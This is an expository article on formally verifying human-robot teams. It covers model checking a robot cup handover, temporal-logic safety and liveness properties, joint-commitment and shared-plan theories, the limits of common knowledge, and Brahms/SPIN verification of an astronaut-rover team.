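# Formal Verification of Human-Robot Teamwork: Modelling Trust and Shared Goals

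## What it means to verify a human-robot team

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system has a stated property. Aircraft engineers use it, for example, to prove that control software can never be in take-off mode and landing mode at once. When a robot works with people, the model must also represent the people, and researchers disagree about how to do that.

A test follows one run of the system, and a robot that makes its own decisions around people has far more possible runs than anyone can try. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, conclude from a survey of the field that testing and simulation alone are not enough for such machines. A proof covers every run of the model but nothing outside it, which is a serious limit when part of the system is a human being. Kress-Gazit, Eder and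 colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, call it unrealistic to verify a complete human-robot system. They see much of the value in having to write down the assumptions about what the robot, its surroundings and the person do. If the person does something else, the guarantee no longer holds, but everyone can see which assumption failed.

### What makes it a team

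Unlike a drill, a teammate has its own part in a job, and the job fails if either side leaves its part undone. This is usually called interdependence. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* places it on a scale from co-existence through cooperation and collaboration to teaming, with each step closer and more interdependent than the last.

The line between teamwork and ordinary human-robot interaction is usable but not sharp. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) drew 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers, keeping only those that support coordinated roles, shared responsibility or distributed decisions toward a common objective. Two researchers read the sources independently and at first agreed on 87% of what to extract. Much of their disagreement was about where teamwork ends and ordinary interaction begins.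 The same problem appears in experiments. According to *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026), interdependence separates teaming from tool use, yet in one cluster of the "teams" that experimenters have studied, it is hard to explain how the AI is more than a simple tool.

For verification a rougher test will do: is there a joint plan, one whose steps the person and the robot divide between them and which succeeds only if both do their part? Three cases that pass it:

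- Space. Fisher, Pearce and colleagues (2005), in *Towards the Verification of Human-Robot Teams*, describe two astronauts exploring a planetary surface while robots follow them as radio relays, carry their tools and take pictures. If the connection drops, software on both sides alerts the astronaut and offers steps to restore it.
- Care. A dressing robot pulls a sleeve over someone's arm. The robot needs the user to keep still, and the user needs the robot to pause when they don't. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, worked through 146 requirements for such a robot, all of which came from an analysis of what could go wrong.
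- Manufacturing. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, studied BERT 2, a humanoid upper body that helps a person assemble a table by handing over the parts. The person says they are ready, looks at the part and pulls gently, and the robot lets go.

### Checking a handover

The handover is small enough to verify by hand. In this version, the robot hands over a cup instead of the table part. Three facts, each with two possible values, describe the situation: who holds the cup, whether the robot's grip is open, and whether the robot believes that the person has a grip. Together they give eight states. A belief here is a value stored in the robot's program that a sensor sets and the program acts on.

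| State | Who holds the cup | Robot's grip | Robot believes the person has a grip | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | robot only | closed | no | the start |
| 2 | robot only | closed | yes | a false belief |
| 3 | robot only | open | no | the cup falls |
| 4 | robot only | open | yes | the cup falls |
| 5 | person | closed | no | the person has a grip, the robot has not registered it |
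| 6 | person | closed | yes | ready for release |
| 7 | person | open | no | a release without the belief |
| 8 | person | open | yes | the handover is complete |

In state 1, the person may take hold of the cup or wait as long as they like. One step after the person takes hold, the sensor sets the belief to "yes". One step after that, the robot opens its grip, and it has no other rule for doing so.

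The property to check is that the robot never opens its grip unless the person holds the cup. Model checking verifies this automatically by searching every reachable state of a model. Starting from state 1, the search finds states 5, 6 and 8, and then nothing new. The grip is open only in state 8, where the person holds the cup, so the property holds. There are infinitely many runs, because the person could wait any number of steps, but the search ends and still covers them all because only four states are reachable.

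Now let the sensor make a mistake. A sleeve brushes against the cup, and the belief switches to "yes" in state 1 although the person has no grip. This adds a single move to the model, and the checker comes back with a counterexample, a run that breaks the property step by step:

1. The robot holds the cup with its grip closed and does not believe that the person has a grip (state 1).
2. The sensor misreads, and the robot now believes that the person has a grip (state 2).
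3. The robot opens its grip, exactly as its rule requires, and the cup falls (state 4).

The robot's program is the same in both models. Both models, even the one where the cup ends up on the floor, satisfy a slightly different property: the robot never opens its grip unless it *believes* the person holds the cup. It is easy to prove this second property and think one has proved the first.

Even with a perfect sensor, the robot can release the cup when the person is not holding it. Suppose the only change to the model is that the person may also let go at any moment. They take the cup (state 5), the sensor registers it (state 6), they let go (state 2), and the robot releases before the sensor reads again (state 4). The robot's belief that the person had the cup was true when it formed but no longer true when the robot acted on it.

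One published requirement for BERT 2 is that the robot shall not hand over the object if the human is not ready. When a check fails, the fault may lie in the design, the model or the formula written for the requirement, as Webster and colleagues point out, and a counterexample does not show which.

### Properties in words and symbols

To feed a property to a checker one needs a language for it. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about order in time, and linear temporal logic (LTL) is the commonest form. As Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, set it out, LTL starts from statements that are either true or false at each step of a run, such as "the grip is open". It joins them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→), and adds operators for time:

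- G φ: φ holds now and at every later step ("always").
- F φ: φ holds now or at some later step ("eventually").
- X φ: φ holds at the next step.
- φ U ψ: ψ holds at some point, and φ holds at every step until then.

A model satisfies a formula if every run of the model does.

A safety property means that something bad never happens. For the cup it is

G (open → held)

or in words: at every step, if the grip is open, the person holds the cup. The dressing robot must stop moving as soon as it loses track of the user. Chakraborty and colleagues entered this in FRET, a NASA tool that turns structured English into logic, and the result, with shorter names, is

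G ((¬lost ∧ X lost) → X stopped) ∧ (lost → stopped)

The formula requires the robot to have stopped by the step at which it loses sight of the user, and to start out stopped if the user is out of view at the start. "Immediately" here means in the same step of the model, which, as they note, does not show that the physical arm stops with zero delay. The formula also requires a standstill only at the step when the user is lost. Unless another requirement forbids it, the robot may start moving again one step later with the user still out of view.

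Safety alone is cheap. A robot that never opens its hand will never drop a cup. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give the case of a self-driving car that waits to join a motorway until no other vehicle is near, which on a busy road means that it never joins at all. So one also needs liveness properties, which mean that something good eventually happens. The plainest is

F (open ∧ held)

that is, the handover takes place sooner or later. In the cup model this fails even with a perfect sensor, because the person may stand there and wait for ever. What the robot can promise is a response:

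G (held → F open)

The model satisfies the requirement that whenever the person holds the cup, the robot eventually opens its grip. Without that condition, the requirement fails because nothing in the model makes the person hold the cup. "Eventually" may mean after a very long time, so engineers often add a deadline. One dressing requirement called for corrective action "in a timely manner", and the formal version sets the limit at 30 seconds.

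Real sensors err at some rate, so a demand that nothing ever go wrong may be one that no robot can meet. Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a property is to hold, and a requirement then sets a bound:

P ≥ 0.95 [ F handed_over ]

Webster and colleagues required BERT 2's handovers to succeed eventually with a probability of at least 95% in a factory, but accepted 60% in a research laboratory. BERT 2 lets go only if its sensors confirm the person's gaze, the pull on the object and the position of the hand. The model assumes that each sensor is right 95% of the time, a first estimate made without measurements. If the errors are independent, all three sensors recognise a fully ready person in about 86% of rounds (0.95³), so the robot will often have to read them again before its time runs out. If the person is not looking, pulling or touching the object, all three sensors are wrong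 together in about one round in 8,000 (0.05³), compared with one in 20 for a single sensor. The extra sensors therefore improve safety but make it harder to meet the liveness requirement that the handover eventually succeeds.

Those numbers apply to the robot. For the person, the same model sets the chance of losing interest to zero and treats gaze, pull and hand position as always acceptable. It therefore gives the success rate with an ideal partner, which is what the modellers wanted because they were interested in the robot's reliability.

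The bounds often come from judgement. The dressing robot must detect possible collisions with "a high level of accuracy", which became a probability of at least 0.9 on the advice of an expert who had run dressing experiments. A checker needs a number like this, even one open to criticism, because it cannot test the original wording.

Requirements can also contradict one another before any robot exists. A set of requirements is realisable if some system could satisfy all of them at once. In the dressing set, one rule required the robot to confirm a command immediately whenever there was ambiguity or risk. Another required it to use more than one channel of communication before confirming an incomplete spoken command. When a command is incomplete and a risk is present, the first rule forces the robot to confirm without ensuring that it has already used more than one channel. FRET's realisability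 check found this conflict.

### Beliefs, trust and shared understanding

The cup robot has one belief and one rule. A BDI agent is a fuller version of the same idea. It is a program whose designers describe its behaviour in terms of its beliefs (what it takes to be true), its desires (what it would like to bring about) and its intentions (what it has committed itself to doing). This makes it possible to check why an agent acts as well as what it does. Fisher and colleagues imagine a robot on Mars that has orders to photograph two places when an astronaut interrupts to request a third. One can then check that the robot breaks off its task, photographs the right place, resumes when told to, and eventually has all three pictures. In some cases the check can run directly on the agent's program, without a separate model; *Safe-ROS* (2025) does this for a BDI agent that has to meet safety requirements.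 Fisher and colleagues also propose describing simple human behaviour in the same terms, so that the check can include the person as another agent.

Several other words for what goes on between teammates have an everyday meaning that is too loose to check.

Trust has two standard definitions. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define it as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting that party to do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define it as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Formal accounts mostly keep one teammate's estimate, under uncertainty, that another will do what a goal requires, because this part can be expressed as a number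 or in a logic.

Reliance is the observable act of leaving a task to a teammate. It can result from trust, but a person whose hands are full may let a robot carry a cup without trusting it. Someone who trusts the robot completely may also prefer to carry the cup themselves. Trust is calibrated when it matches the teammate's actual reliability.

Researchers disagree about whether trust belongs in a model of a team. *Humans and cyber-physical systems as teammates?* accepts shared goals and complementary abilities as features of teamwork in manufacturing, but holds that mutual trust does not apply there. Kress-Gazit and colleagues argue that trust does belong in the model, at least where a person and a robot share control. The robot then needs to estimate whether the person can do their part and how tired they are, because this determines when it should step in. They add that ordinary safety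 and liveness properties cannot express this.

A shared goal is one that each teammate holds and believes the others hold too. If the person reaches out to push the cup away, the hands meet exactly as in a handover, and there is no shared goal. (Joint intention is stronger, since it also obliges each member to tell the others when the goal is achieved, impossible or pointless.)

A mental model is a person's or robot's internal picture of how a task, a machine or a teammate works. Teammates have shared mental models when their pictures agree closely enough for them to coordinate. The idea goes back to *Shared Mental Models in Expert Team Decision Making* (Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse, 1993). Suppose a robot handing over a cup waits for a tug before it lets go, while the person waits for it to let go before pulling. Both expectations are reasonable, but neither teammate acts, so the handover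 never happens. A checker can catch this only if the formal model includes the person's expectations.

### What should stand for the person?

The cup model gave the person a couple of free moves and no reasons for making them. Researchers have put at least five different things in that place:

1. An agent with beliefs and goals, who takes the cup because they want it and believe that the robot is offering it.
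2. A degree of trust, which rises and falls with the robot's record and governs whether the person reaches for the cup or fetches their own.
3. A mental picture of the robot, which may be wrong, so that a check can find the run in which the person waits for a release that never comes.
4. A source of chance and error, with some probability of looking away, tiring or letting go too soon.
5. Almost nothing: the person may do anything physically possible, and the proof has to rest on what the robot does.

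## Shared goals as joint commitments

Once the model includes the person's beliefs and goals, one can define a shared goal in logic. If team members only have the same goal and believe that the others have it too, the first misunderstanding can end their cooperation.

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) uses the example of two drivers to show that people can each intend to do their part, and know that the other does too, without being committed to acting together. A leads the way, and B follows until B knows the way home. If A then realises that he has no idea where B lives, he has to give up a goal he believes impossible, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding away without explanation. Even if A never does this, B may take one odd turn as a sign that A is lost, and make other plans. If B's car breaks down, he may not dare to pull over, in case A thinks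 that B now knows the way.

The drivers lack a commitment to the trip as a joint effort. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) use the same convoy to argue that members who make this commitment accept some overhead, mostly communication, in return for sharing the load in a way that withstands certain failures and misunderstandings.

### From one agent's goal to a joint commitment

The construction starts with a single agent. An agent x has a *persistent goal* p, relative to a reason q, if

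Bel_x ¬p ∧ Goal_x F p ∧ (Goal_x F p W (Bel_x p ∨ Bel_x G ¬p ∨ Bel_x ¬q))

In words, x believes that p is not yet true, wants it to become true, and goes on wanting this until x believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q no longer holds. W is a weaker "until" than U because the condition after it may never come about, in which case the goal lasts forever. Levesque and colleagues call such an agent fanatically committed. The agent cannot drop this goal for a more urgent one unless q is written to include that exception.

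Replacing belief with *common belief* is not enough to extend the definition to two agents. Common belief, which Levesque and colleagues call mutual belief, means that both believe something, both believe that both believe it, and so on without end. The lost driver is a counterexample. He alone believes that the goal is impossible, so he drops it. But the definition lets the shared goal end only once there is common belief that it is impossible, so the two drivers would never have had a joint commitment.

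The repair is to let a member stop pursuing the goal as long as they take on the job of telling the others. Stone (2004), in *Autonomous Multiagent Systems*, a set of lecture slides, calls the resulting attitude a *weak achievement goal*. A member has one if any of these is true of them:

- They want p to become true.
- They believe that p is already true, and have the goal that the team know it.
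- They believe that p is impossible, and have the goal that the team know it.
- They believe that p no longer matters because q has failed, and have the goal that the team know it.

Two agents x and y have a *joint persistent goal* if

CB ¬p ∧ CB (Goal_x F p ∧ Goal_y F p) ∧ (CB (Weak_x p ∧ Weak_y p) W (CB p ∨ CB G ¬p ∨ CB ¬q))

where CB stands for common belief and Weak for the weak achievement goal. At the start, both want p and this is common belief. After that, each can count only on the other's weak goal, because the other may have discovered something and be about to say so.

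A *joint intention* is a team's joint persistent goal to carry out an action together, with common belief throughout that the members are doing it. Levesque and colleagues expect members to say something like "Ready" at the start and an occasional "uh-huh" along the way. A joint intention does not commit members to doing their own parts alone. If two people intend to lift a piano together and one finds that the other cannot lift, the first may refuse to lift too.

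The definitions do not mention talking, yet they yield a duty to communicate. Suppose x privately discovers that p is impossible.

1. Goals have to be consistent with beliefs, so x stops wanting p.
2. There is no common belief yet that p is impossible, so x must still have the weak achievement goal.
3. The only case of it that fits is the one where x has the goal that the team know.
4. x keeps that goal until there is common belief, and the usual way to create common belief is to say something.

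Levesque and colleagues prove this for impossible goals and goals already reached, provided x does not later change their mind about the discovery. Given Stone's fourth case, the same proof steps work for a goal that nobody needs any more.

### A handover that the person no longer wants

Let p be "the person has the cup and the robot has let go", and let q be "the person wants a drink". The person asks for the cup, the robot holds it out, and the two have a joint persistent goal to achieve p, relative to q. Then the phone rings and the person no longer wants a drink, so q is false.

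A person with only an individual goal could turn away and leave the robot with its arm out. Under the joint commitment, the person must still tell the robot that q has failed, because it does not yet know. They can say "No, thanks", or shake their head if the robot can see it and they can see that the robot has seen it.

Meanwhile, the robot has seen the person withdraw their hand. It may suspect that the person has lost interest, but a suspicion does not release it from the commitment. Levesque and colleagues insist on this because a team whose members quit at the first doubt would be no better off than the convoy. The robot keeps offering the cup, or asks, until it learns whether the person still wants it. It can reasonably persist because its partner is committed to telling it if the effort is pointless.

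The 1990 definition includes q but has only the first three cases, and the missing fourth matters here. A person who no longer wants a drink believes neither that the handover has happened nor that it never could. Only the first case is left, so they would have to go on wanting the cup until the robot knew that they didn't want the drink.

"Duty" is a slightly misleading word because, in this theory, a person who walks off in silence has not broken a rule. Their silence shows that the definition of joint commitment was never satisfied, so no such commitment existed. The robot cannot know this in advance, and Levesque and colleagues admit that their account offers no test for recognising true commitment. By contrast, according to *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, joint commitments in Margaret Gilbert's account carry inherent obligations to act. Bratman (2008) accepts that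 such obligations are extremely common when people act together in small groups but doubts that they are essential.

### Shared plans and collective intentions

A joint persistent goal specifies what the team wants but not who does what. The theory of SharedPlans starts with the plan. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) builds on an earlier version of the theory by Grosz and Candace Sidner, which avoided having one agent intend to do another agent's act. SharedPlans therefore has two kinds of intention. An agent can intend *to* do something, which requires believing that it can, or intend *that* something be the case, such as a teammate's success.

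When the robot and the person assemble a table, the robot intends to pass the leg and intends that the person manage to screw it on. The second intention gives it a reason to hold the leg steady or move its arm out of the way. Their plan may be partial at first, because they have agreed to build the table but haven't decided who holds the top. It becomes a full plan once they settle the remaining steps. The earlier version in *Collaborative Plans for Group Activities* (Grosz and Kraus, 1993) also allows contracting out, so a delivery cart that belongs to no team could bring the screws.

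Levesque and colleagues used their convoy example to criticise Grosz and Sidner's account, among others. They argue that if A's own intention lapses, nothing else would make A tell B. An intention that the group succeed gives a robot good reason to report a problem, such as a missing screw, as long as success still looks possible. Anyone who also wants the robot to report hopeless cases would be wise to specify that separately.

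In *Collective Intentions*, Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge (2002) require every team member to intend the common goal and to intend that all the others share this intention. The team exists exactly as long as this collective intention does. If one member drops their individual intention, the others replan so that the goal is still achieved. This suits a factory better than a kitchen, because the definition, read literally, gives a robot a reason to change the mind of a person who has just decided against a drink.

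*A Tuning Machine for Cooperative Problem Solving* (Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge, 2004) defines a *collective commitment*, which assigns work to team members, as a collective intention alone does not. It usually contains a collective intention, and it adds a plan that names who does each step, promises between pairs of members to do those steps, and beliefs that the plan will work and that the promises exist. In the paper's example, one agent proves two lemmas while another derives a theorem from them, and a third then checks the proofs.

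### Why messages cannot create common knowledge

These accounts all rely on common belief, and Levesque and colleagues assume that a team can always reach it. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) shows how strong this assumption is. The paper deals with common *knowledge*, which has the same infinitely nested levels as common belief but requires that what is known be true.

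Two generals on opposite hills can win only if they attack at the same moment. Neither will attack without being sure that the other will too, and their only link is a messenger who may not get through. No number of messages is enough. If some plan worked with k + 1 delivered messages, the sender of the last one would attack without knowing whether it had arrived, so the receiver would have to attack whether it arrived or not. The last message would therefore be unnecessary, and k would be enough. Repeating the argument removes every message, but with no messages the second general would never have heard of the attack.

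The handover has the same structure if the robot and the person sometimes fail to hear each other. Consider four situations:

1. The person still wants the cup and has said nothing.
2. The person has changed their mind and said so, but the robot missed it.
3. The robot heard and answered "all right", but the person missed the answer.
4. The person heard the answer.

The robot cannot tell situation 1 from 2, the person cannot tell 2 from 3, and the robot cannot tell 3 from 4. Halpern and Moses prove that a fact is common knowledge in a situation only if it holds in every situation reachable through a chain of such confusions. The chain from 4 leads back to 1, where the person still wants the cup. So even in 4, where both know the truth and both know that both know it, the change of mind is not common knowledge. Another reply would add another level of knowledge and make the chain longer, but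 the chain would still lead back to 1.

In general, when messages may fail to arrive, sending them cannot create common knowledge that would not have arisen without them. Guaranteed delivery is not enough to create it either. If a message takes either no time or ε seconds, and nobody can tell which, each further level of "she knows that he knows" takes another ε seconds, so the infinitely many levels that common knowledge requires are never completed. Strictly speaking, this applies even to people in the same room, because nobody can be sure exactly when the others took in what someone said.

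### What teams can have instead

People and machines do coordinate. Halpern and Moses explain that this is possible because only exactly simultaneous action requires full common knowledge, and looser coordination requires less.

| Weaker condition | What it needs | What the team gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of levels, such as "both know that both know" | A delivered message for each further level | Guaranteed simultaneous action |
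| Everyone comes to know within ε seconds | Delivery within a known window | Simultaneity: actions may be up to ε seconds apart |
| Everyone comes to know eventually | Delivery that never fails, however late | Any deadline |
| Everyone knows at time T on their own clock | Clocks, and a known limit on delay | Precision, if the clocks disagree |
| If one acts, the other very probably does too | Known odds of losing a message | Certainty: one of them may act alone |

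If the channel may lose every message, the two generals in the coordinated attack problem cannot even guarantee that if one attacks, the other will *eventually* follow. A designer with an unreliable radio link therefore has to accept a probabilistic guarantee of coordination or improve the link.

Teammates can also act as if they had common knowledge. A robot might treat the handover as cancelled the moment it sends the message, and the person might do so on hearing it. Between those two moments, the robot is wrong about what the person knows. This is harmless if nothing depends on it, but not if the robot drives off with the cup while the person is still reaching for it. Common belief is easier to achieve than common knowledge because a belief, like the robot's here, can be false.

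Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge let the designer choose how strong the belief must be. For each part of a collective commitment, the members may have common belief, each may believe it separately, or only some may believe it. At one extreme, researchers discuss everything openly. At the other, a mastermind tells each spy only what that spy's own task requires, so some may not know the goal or who else is on the team. A factory worker who knows only that the robot will pass the next component is closer to the spies. Such a team is easy to set up, but its members cannot easily notice that the plan has failed or take over one another's work.

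Combining two of these results gives a neater way to end a joint commitment. Levesque and colleagues suggest in a footnote that q can contain an expiry date. Halpern and Moses observe that if everyone can read the same clock, then at five o'clock it is common knowledge that it is five o'clock. An astronaut and a robot who agreed in advance to give up at five can therefore end their commitment together even if their radio failed at noon. This requires clocks that agree, and it may keep them both committed long after one of them knows the goal is hopeless.

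### Properties to check in a joint plan

Each definition suggests requirements for a joint plan. Below, r is the robot, h is the human, and drop_x means x has given up the goal.

- From the persistent goal: the robot never gives up without a permitted reason.
 G (drop_r → (Bel_r done ∨ Bel_r impossible ∨ Bel_r unwanted))
- From the joint persistent goal: no member drops the goal without the other learning of it.
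 G (drop_h → F Bel_r drop_h) ∧ G (drop_r → F Bel_h drop_r)
- From joint intention: while the action is under way, both believe that it is.
 G (underway → (Bel_r underway ∧ Bel_h underway))
- From SharedPlans: when work starts on a full plan, every step has someone who intends to do it and believes that they can.
- From collective commitment: whoever has a step has promised it to a particular teammate, and that teammate believes so.

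These formulas use only one level of belief, but more are possible. In a small finite model, a checker can even test common knowledge by following chains of situations that the agents cannot tell apart, as in the four situations above. Proving a formula from the axioms alone is much harder. Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge report that their logic is EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

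The second requirement fails if the person says "no, thanks" only once. The checker finds a counterexample in which the robot misses the message and holds out the cup forever. Letting the person repeat the message until the robot answers does not fix this, because the model still contains a run in which the robot misses every repetition. The property holds only with an added assumption, for example that a message repeated forever eventually gets through.

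The requirement also has no deadline. In the unlucky handover described earlier, the person takes the cup and then lets go just before the robot releases it. Suppose they say "no, thanks" as they let go, and the robot hears this one step later. The requirement is satisfied because the robot has learned of the change of mind, but the cup still falls. Preventing this requires both the safety property and a plan that makes the person keep hold until the robot confirms that it still has the cup.

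Engineers can program the robot to report that it is giving up on the shared goal, but the proof has to assume that the person will do the same.

### Do people need any of this to cooperate?

Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022), in *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*, write that philosophers have explained joint action for four decades by special states of mind in the participants. They propose to explain it by a collective goal instead, and leave open which mental states, if any, participants must share. Blomberg, in *Intentional cooperation and acting as part of a single body*, suggests that people can cooperate by acting as though they were parts of one well-functioning body. Other researchers do without shared attitudes and treat coordination as managing the interdependence between tasks.

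The standard systems also assume that an agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no person could do. Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge acknowledge that this does not apply to human beings, but reply that they are not offering a psychology of motivation and that collective belief is a useful abstraction for studying teamwork. On this view, the definitions set a standard that an engineer can build a robot to meet, and a person's failure to meet it shows which assumption in the proof was false.

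The reply works less well for joint intention theory, because Levesque and colleagues also want the theory to predict what people say when they work together. *Task-Oriented Dialogues As A Consequence Of Joint Activity* derives from joint intention the confirmations and requests for clarification observed in an experiment. This gives the theory some support, but people might equally say "got it?" out of habit, with no nested beliefs behind it. A proof about a handover depends on whether the person says these things, not on why. We have to observe people to find out whether they tell a *robot* that they have changed their minds.

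## Model checking teams whose members are written as agents

An engineer can check a human-robot team without a full theory of commitment by describing what the person is likely to do on the job in the same language as the robot's program. A model checker can then search everything the two might do together. Fisher and colleagues proposed this in 2005, when NASA was shifting from uncrewed missions towards joint teams of astronauts and robots.

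### Why write a person as an agent?

Fisher and colleagues modelled the human team members as agents partly because people still have to make some of the decisions on a critical mission, and a check of the robot alone would miss those decisions. They also had tools for checking BDI agents, which they hoped to reuse for the whole team. They acknowledged that the weak point of this approach is that people, unlike software agents, do not follow well-defined protocols when they interact.

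Modelling people as agents is convenient, but a better argument for it is that requirements can then refer to their decisions. Suppose the rover must come to help when the astronaut decides to build something. A formula for this requirement needs a symbol for the astronaut's decision, which a model that treats the person as a source of random movements doesn't have. If the model gives both teammates beliefs and goals, a single formula can link one teammate's goal to the other's response. A counterexample can then show, for example, that the astronaut had decided to build, but the rover believed the astronaut was resting and so drove off to survey rocks. From this an engineer can tell whether to change the rover, the procedure or the astronaut's training.

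People at work are also easier to describe than people in general. An astronaut outside the habitat follows a schedule and has rehearsed most of it. A list of the astronaut's activities and the conditions for starting each one may describe the day quite well, even if it doesn't explain the astronaut's mind.

### Brahms

NASA had a language, Brahms, for descriptions of this kind. It began at NYNEX, an American telephone company, as a way to simulate how people in an organisation actually do their work, so its agents represented people before they represented robots. NASA's Ames Research Center has developed it since 1998. Fisher and colleagues explain that the same Brahms model can run as a simulation or as live software. The part of a model that describes the robot can therefore become the robot's program, but the part that describes the person remains a prediction of what that person will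 do.

A Brahms model has these main parts:

- **Facts and beliefs.** A fact is true in the modelled world, whether or not any agent believes it. According to Ejenta's *Frames*, a page of the language's documentation, an agent's rules respond to its beliefs. An agent can therefore act on a false one.
- **Workframes.** A workframe is a rule with a condition and a list of things to do when the condition holds, such as moving, sending a message or carrying out an activity that takes time. In one example from Fisher and colleagues, an agent that is hungry enough and has chosen a diner walks to the building where the diner is.
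- **Thoughtframes.** These have conditions too, but they only produce new beliefs, and they take no time.
- **Detectables.** A detectable sits inside a workframe and tells the agent what to watch for during the activity. If the agent detects it, the agent can break off.

When a workframe updates a belief, it can specify two percentages: the chance that the agent's belief changes and the chance that the fact changes. If these are set to 100 and 0, the update changes the agent's belief without changing the fact.

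Brahms agents choose activities rather than reasoning backwards from goals. In the models below, a "goal" is a value stored among the agent's beliefs, such as the belief that its current goal is to build. This is much weaker than a persistent goal in joint intention theory, because Brahms doesn't require the agent to keep the goal or to tell anyone when it drops it. The modeller has to write any such obligations as rules.

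### From Brahms to SPIN

A Brahms simulation produces one run at a time. To cover all possible runs, researchers translate the model into PROMELA, the input language of the SPIN model checker. Engineers have used SPIN on telephone switches, flood barriers and several space missions. Fisher and colleagues expected a direct translation to be a much larger task than going through an existing BDI language, because PROMELA has no construct for belief. A direct translation also needed a precise definition of what each Brahms construct does, and Brahms had none until Stocker, Sierhuis and colleagues wrote one in 2011. In *Verifying Brahms Human-Robot Teamwork Models* (2012), Stocker, Dennis and colleagues presented BrahmsToPromela, a program that automates the translation, and tried it on a model of a robot helper in the home.

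The translator adds a belief operator to SPIN's temporal logic, so that a property can contain beliefs such as Bel_r x. *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification* (Webster, Dixon and colleagues, 2016) describes how the PROMELA model keeps a row of yes-or-no values for each statement about the person, with one value per agent. For the statement "the person wants the robot in the kitchen", the value for the person records whether the person believes it, and the value for the robot records whether the robot believes that the person believes it.

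A Brahms agent believes only what some rule has stored. This avoids one difficulty with the logics of joint commitment, in which agents believe every logical consequence of their beliefs. But the row of values cannot hold a third level, such as the person's belief about what the robot thinks they want, so the operator cannot express common belief.

SPIN checks the translated model, and the result holds for the Brahms model only if the translation is correct. Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, in *Verification for space robotics*, are confident in the translator because it follows the formal definition of Brahms and because researchers have used it on several other human-robot teams. This is decent engineering evidence, but it does not prove that the translator is always correct.

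### An astronaut, a rover and a clock

*Formal Verification of Astronaut-Rover Teams for Planetary Surface Operations* (Webster, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to an astronaut and a rover at a new outpost on the Moon or Mars. The three agents in the model are the astronaut, the rover and a clock that repeatedly sends the other two the time.

The rover has six roles. Four come from a NASA field test in the Mojave Desert in 1999: scouting for good survey sites, filming the astronaut, collecting and documenting samples, and carrying tools and materials. The other two are watching the astronaut pass through the airlock and checking the habitat's structure while the astronaut is inside. The rover has to choose between these roles, and the right choice depends on what the astronaut is doing. The astronaut can build, ask to be filmed, survey rocks, leave the habitat, return to it,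 or dismiss the rover and do something that needs no help.

Two workframes describe how the astronaut comes to build something:

1. *Consider it.* The condition is that the working day is not over, the astronaut is outside the habitat, and they have not yet considered building since the clock last reset the question. The astronaut then records that they have considered it and, with a chance of 25%, forms the goal of building.
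2. *Do it.* The condition is that the astronaut has the goal. They announce this to the rover, walk to the site, build for 60 minutes and drop the goal.

When the rover receives the announcement, it believes the astronaut has the goal and forms its own goal of assisting. While it works, it watches for up to five signs that the astronaut has moved on. If the astronaut decides to survey rocks, the rover aborts its current activity and can respond to the new one.

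Webster and colleagues checked four requirements, all of the form "whenever this is so, that eventually follows". The one about building is

G (Bel_a build → F Bel_r assist)

where a is the astronaut and r the rover.

| Whenever… | …eventually | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| the astronaut turns to something that needs no help | the rover has the goal of surveying alone | 1,348,495 | 37.9 s |
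| the astronaut has the goal of building | the rover has the goal of assisting | 1,160,503 | 31.7 s |
| the astronaut decides to leave the habitat | the rover believes that its camera is streaming | 1,498,157 | 70.3 s |
| the astronaut is in the habitat | the rover has the goal of monitoring the habitat | 1,105,121 | 30.4 s |

SPIN found no errors. The checks needed between about 8 and 10 gigabytes of memory each.

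Webster and colleagues first checked that the astronaut behaves as intended, using six properties such as F Bel_a build. Read in the usual way, this formula means that the astronaut decides to build at some point in every run, but the modelled astronaut may pass up the chance each time. Webster and colleagues call the checks "reachability-style", and they make sense if they mean that each activity occurs in *some* run. This matters because if the astronaut could never decide to build, the requirement about building would hold even for a rover that did nothing.

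The four results are weaker than they look in places. The third requirement counts as safety-critical because the airlock is dangerous, but "eventually" allows the camera to come on after the astronaut has already gone through. A formula closer to the purpose would be

G (depressurising → streaming)

with the actual state of the camera in place of the rover's belief about it. The second requirement has no deadline either, so a rover that forms its goal just as the astronaut puts down the last tool would satisfy it. Nor do the requirements establish a shared goal in the full sense. For that, the astronaut would also have to believe that the rover had taken up the task, and none of the four properties covers this.

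The first version of the model covered a 12-hour day, and SPIN could not check it in a reasonable time, so Webster and colleagues cut the day to five hours. They argue that the missing seven hours only repeated the same choices. This is plausible for a rover whose response depends on what the astronaut is doing at that moment. Detecting a fault that builds up slowly, such as a battery that runs flat in the ninth hour, would require the longer day and a model that includes the battery.

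More teammates make this harder. Cardoso and colleagues consider one astronaut with several rovers, where it is enough for one of them to help. In LTL, the formula has to name every rover, and a proof for five rovers says nothing about six. They turn to first-order temporal logic, which can express "some rover x":

G (build → ∃x F assist(x))

A proof in this logic can cover any number of rovers. However, the example omits the belief operators for simplicity, although they were a large part of the reason for writing the team as agents.

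### What happens to the 25%

The astronaut has a 25% chance of forming the goal of building, and the same chance for each of the other activities. This number affects what happens in a simulation, and Webster and colleagues chose it because it produced an interesting variety of days.

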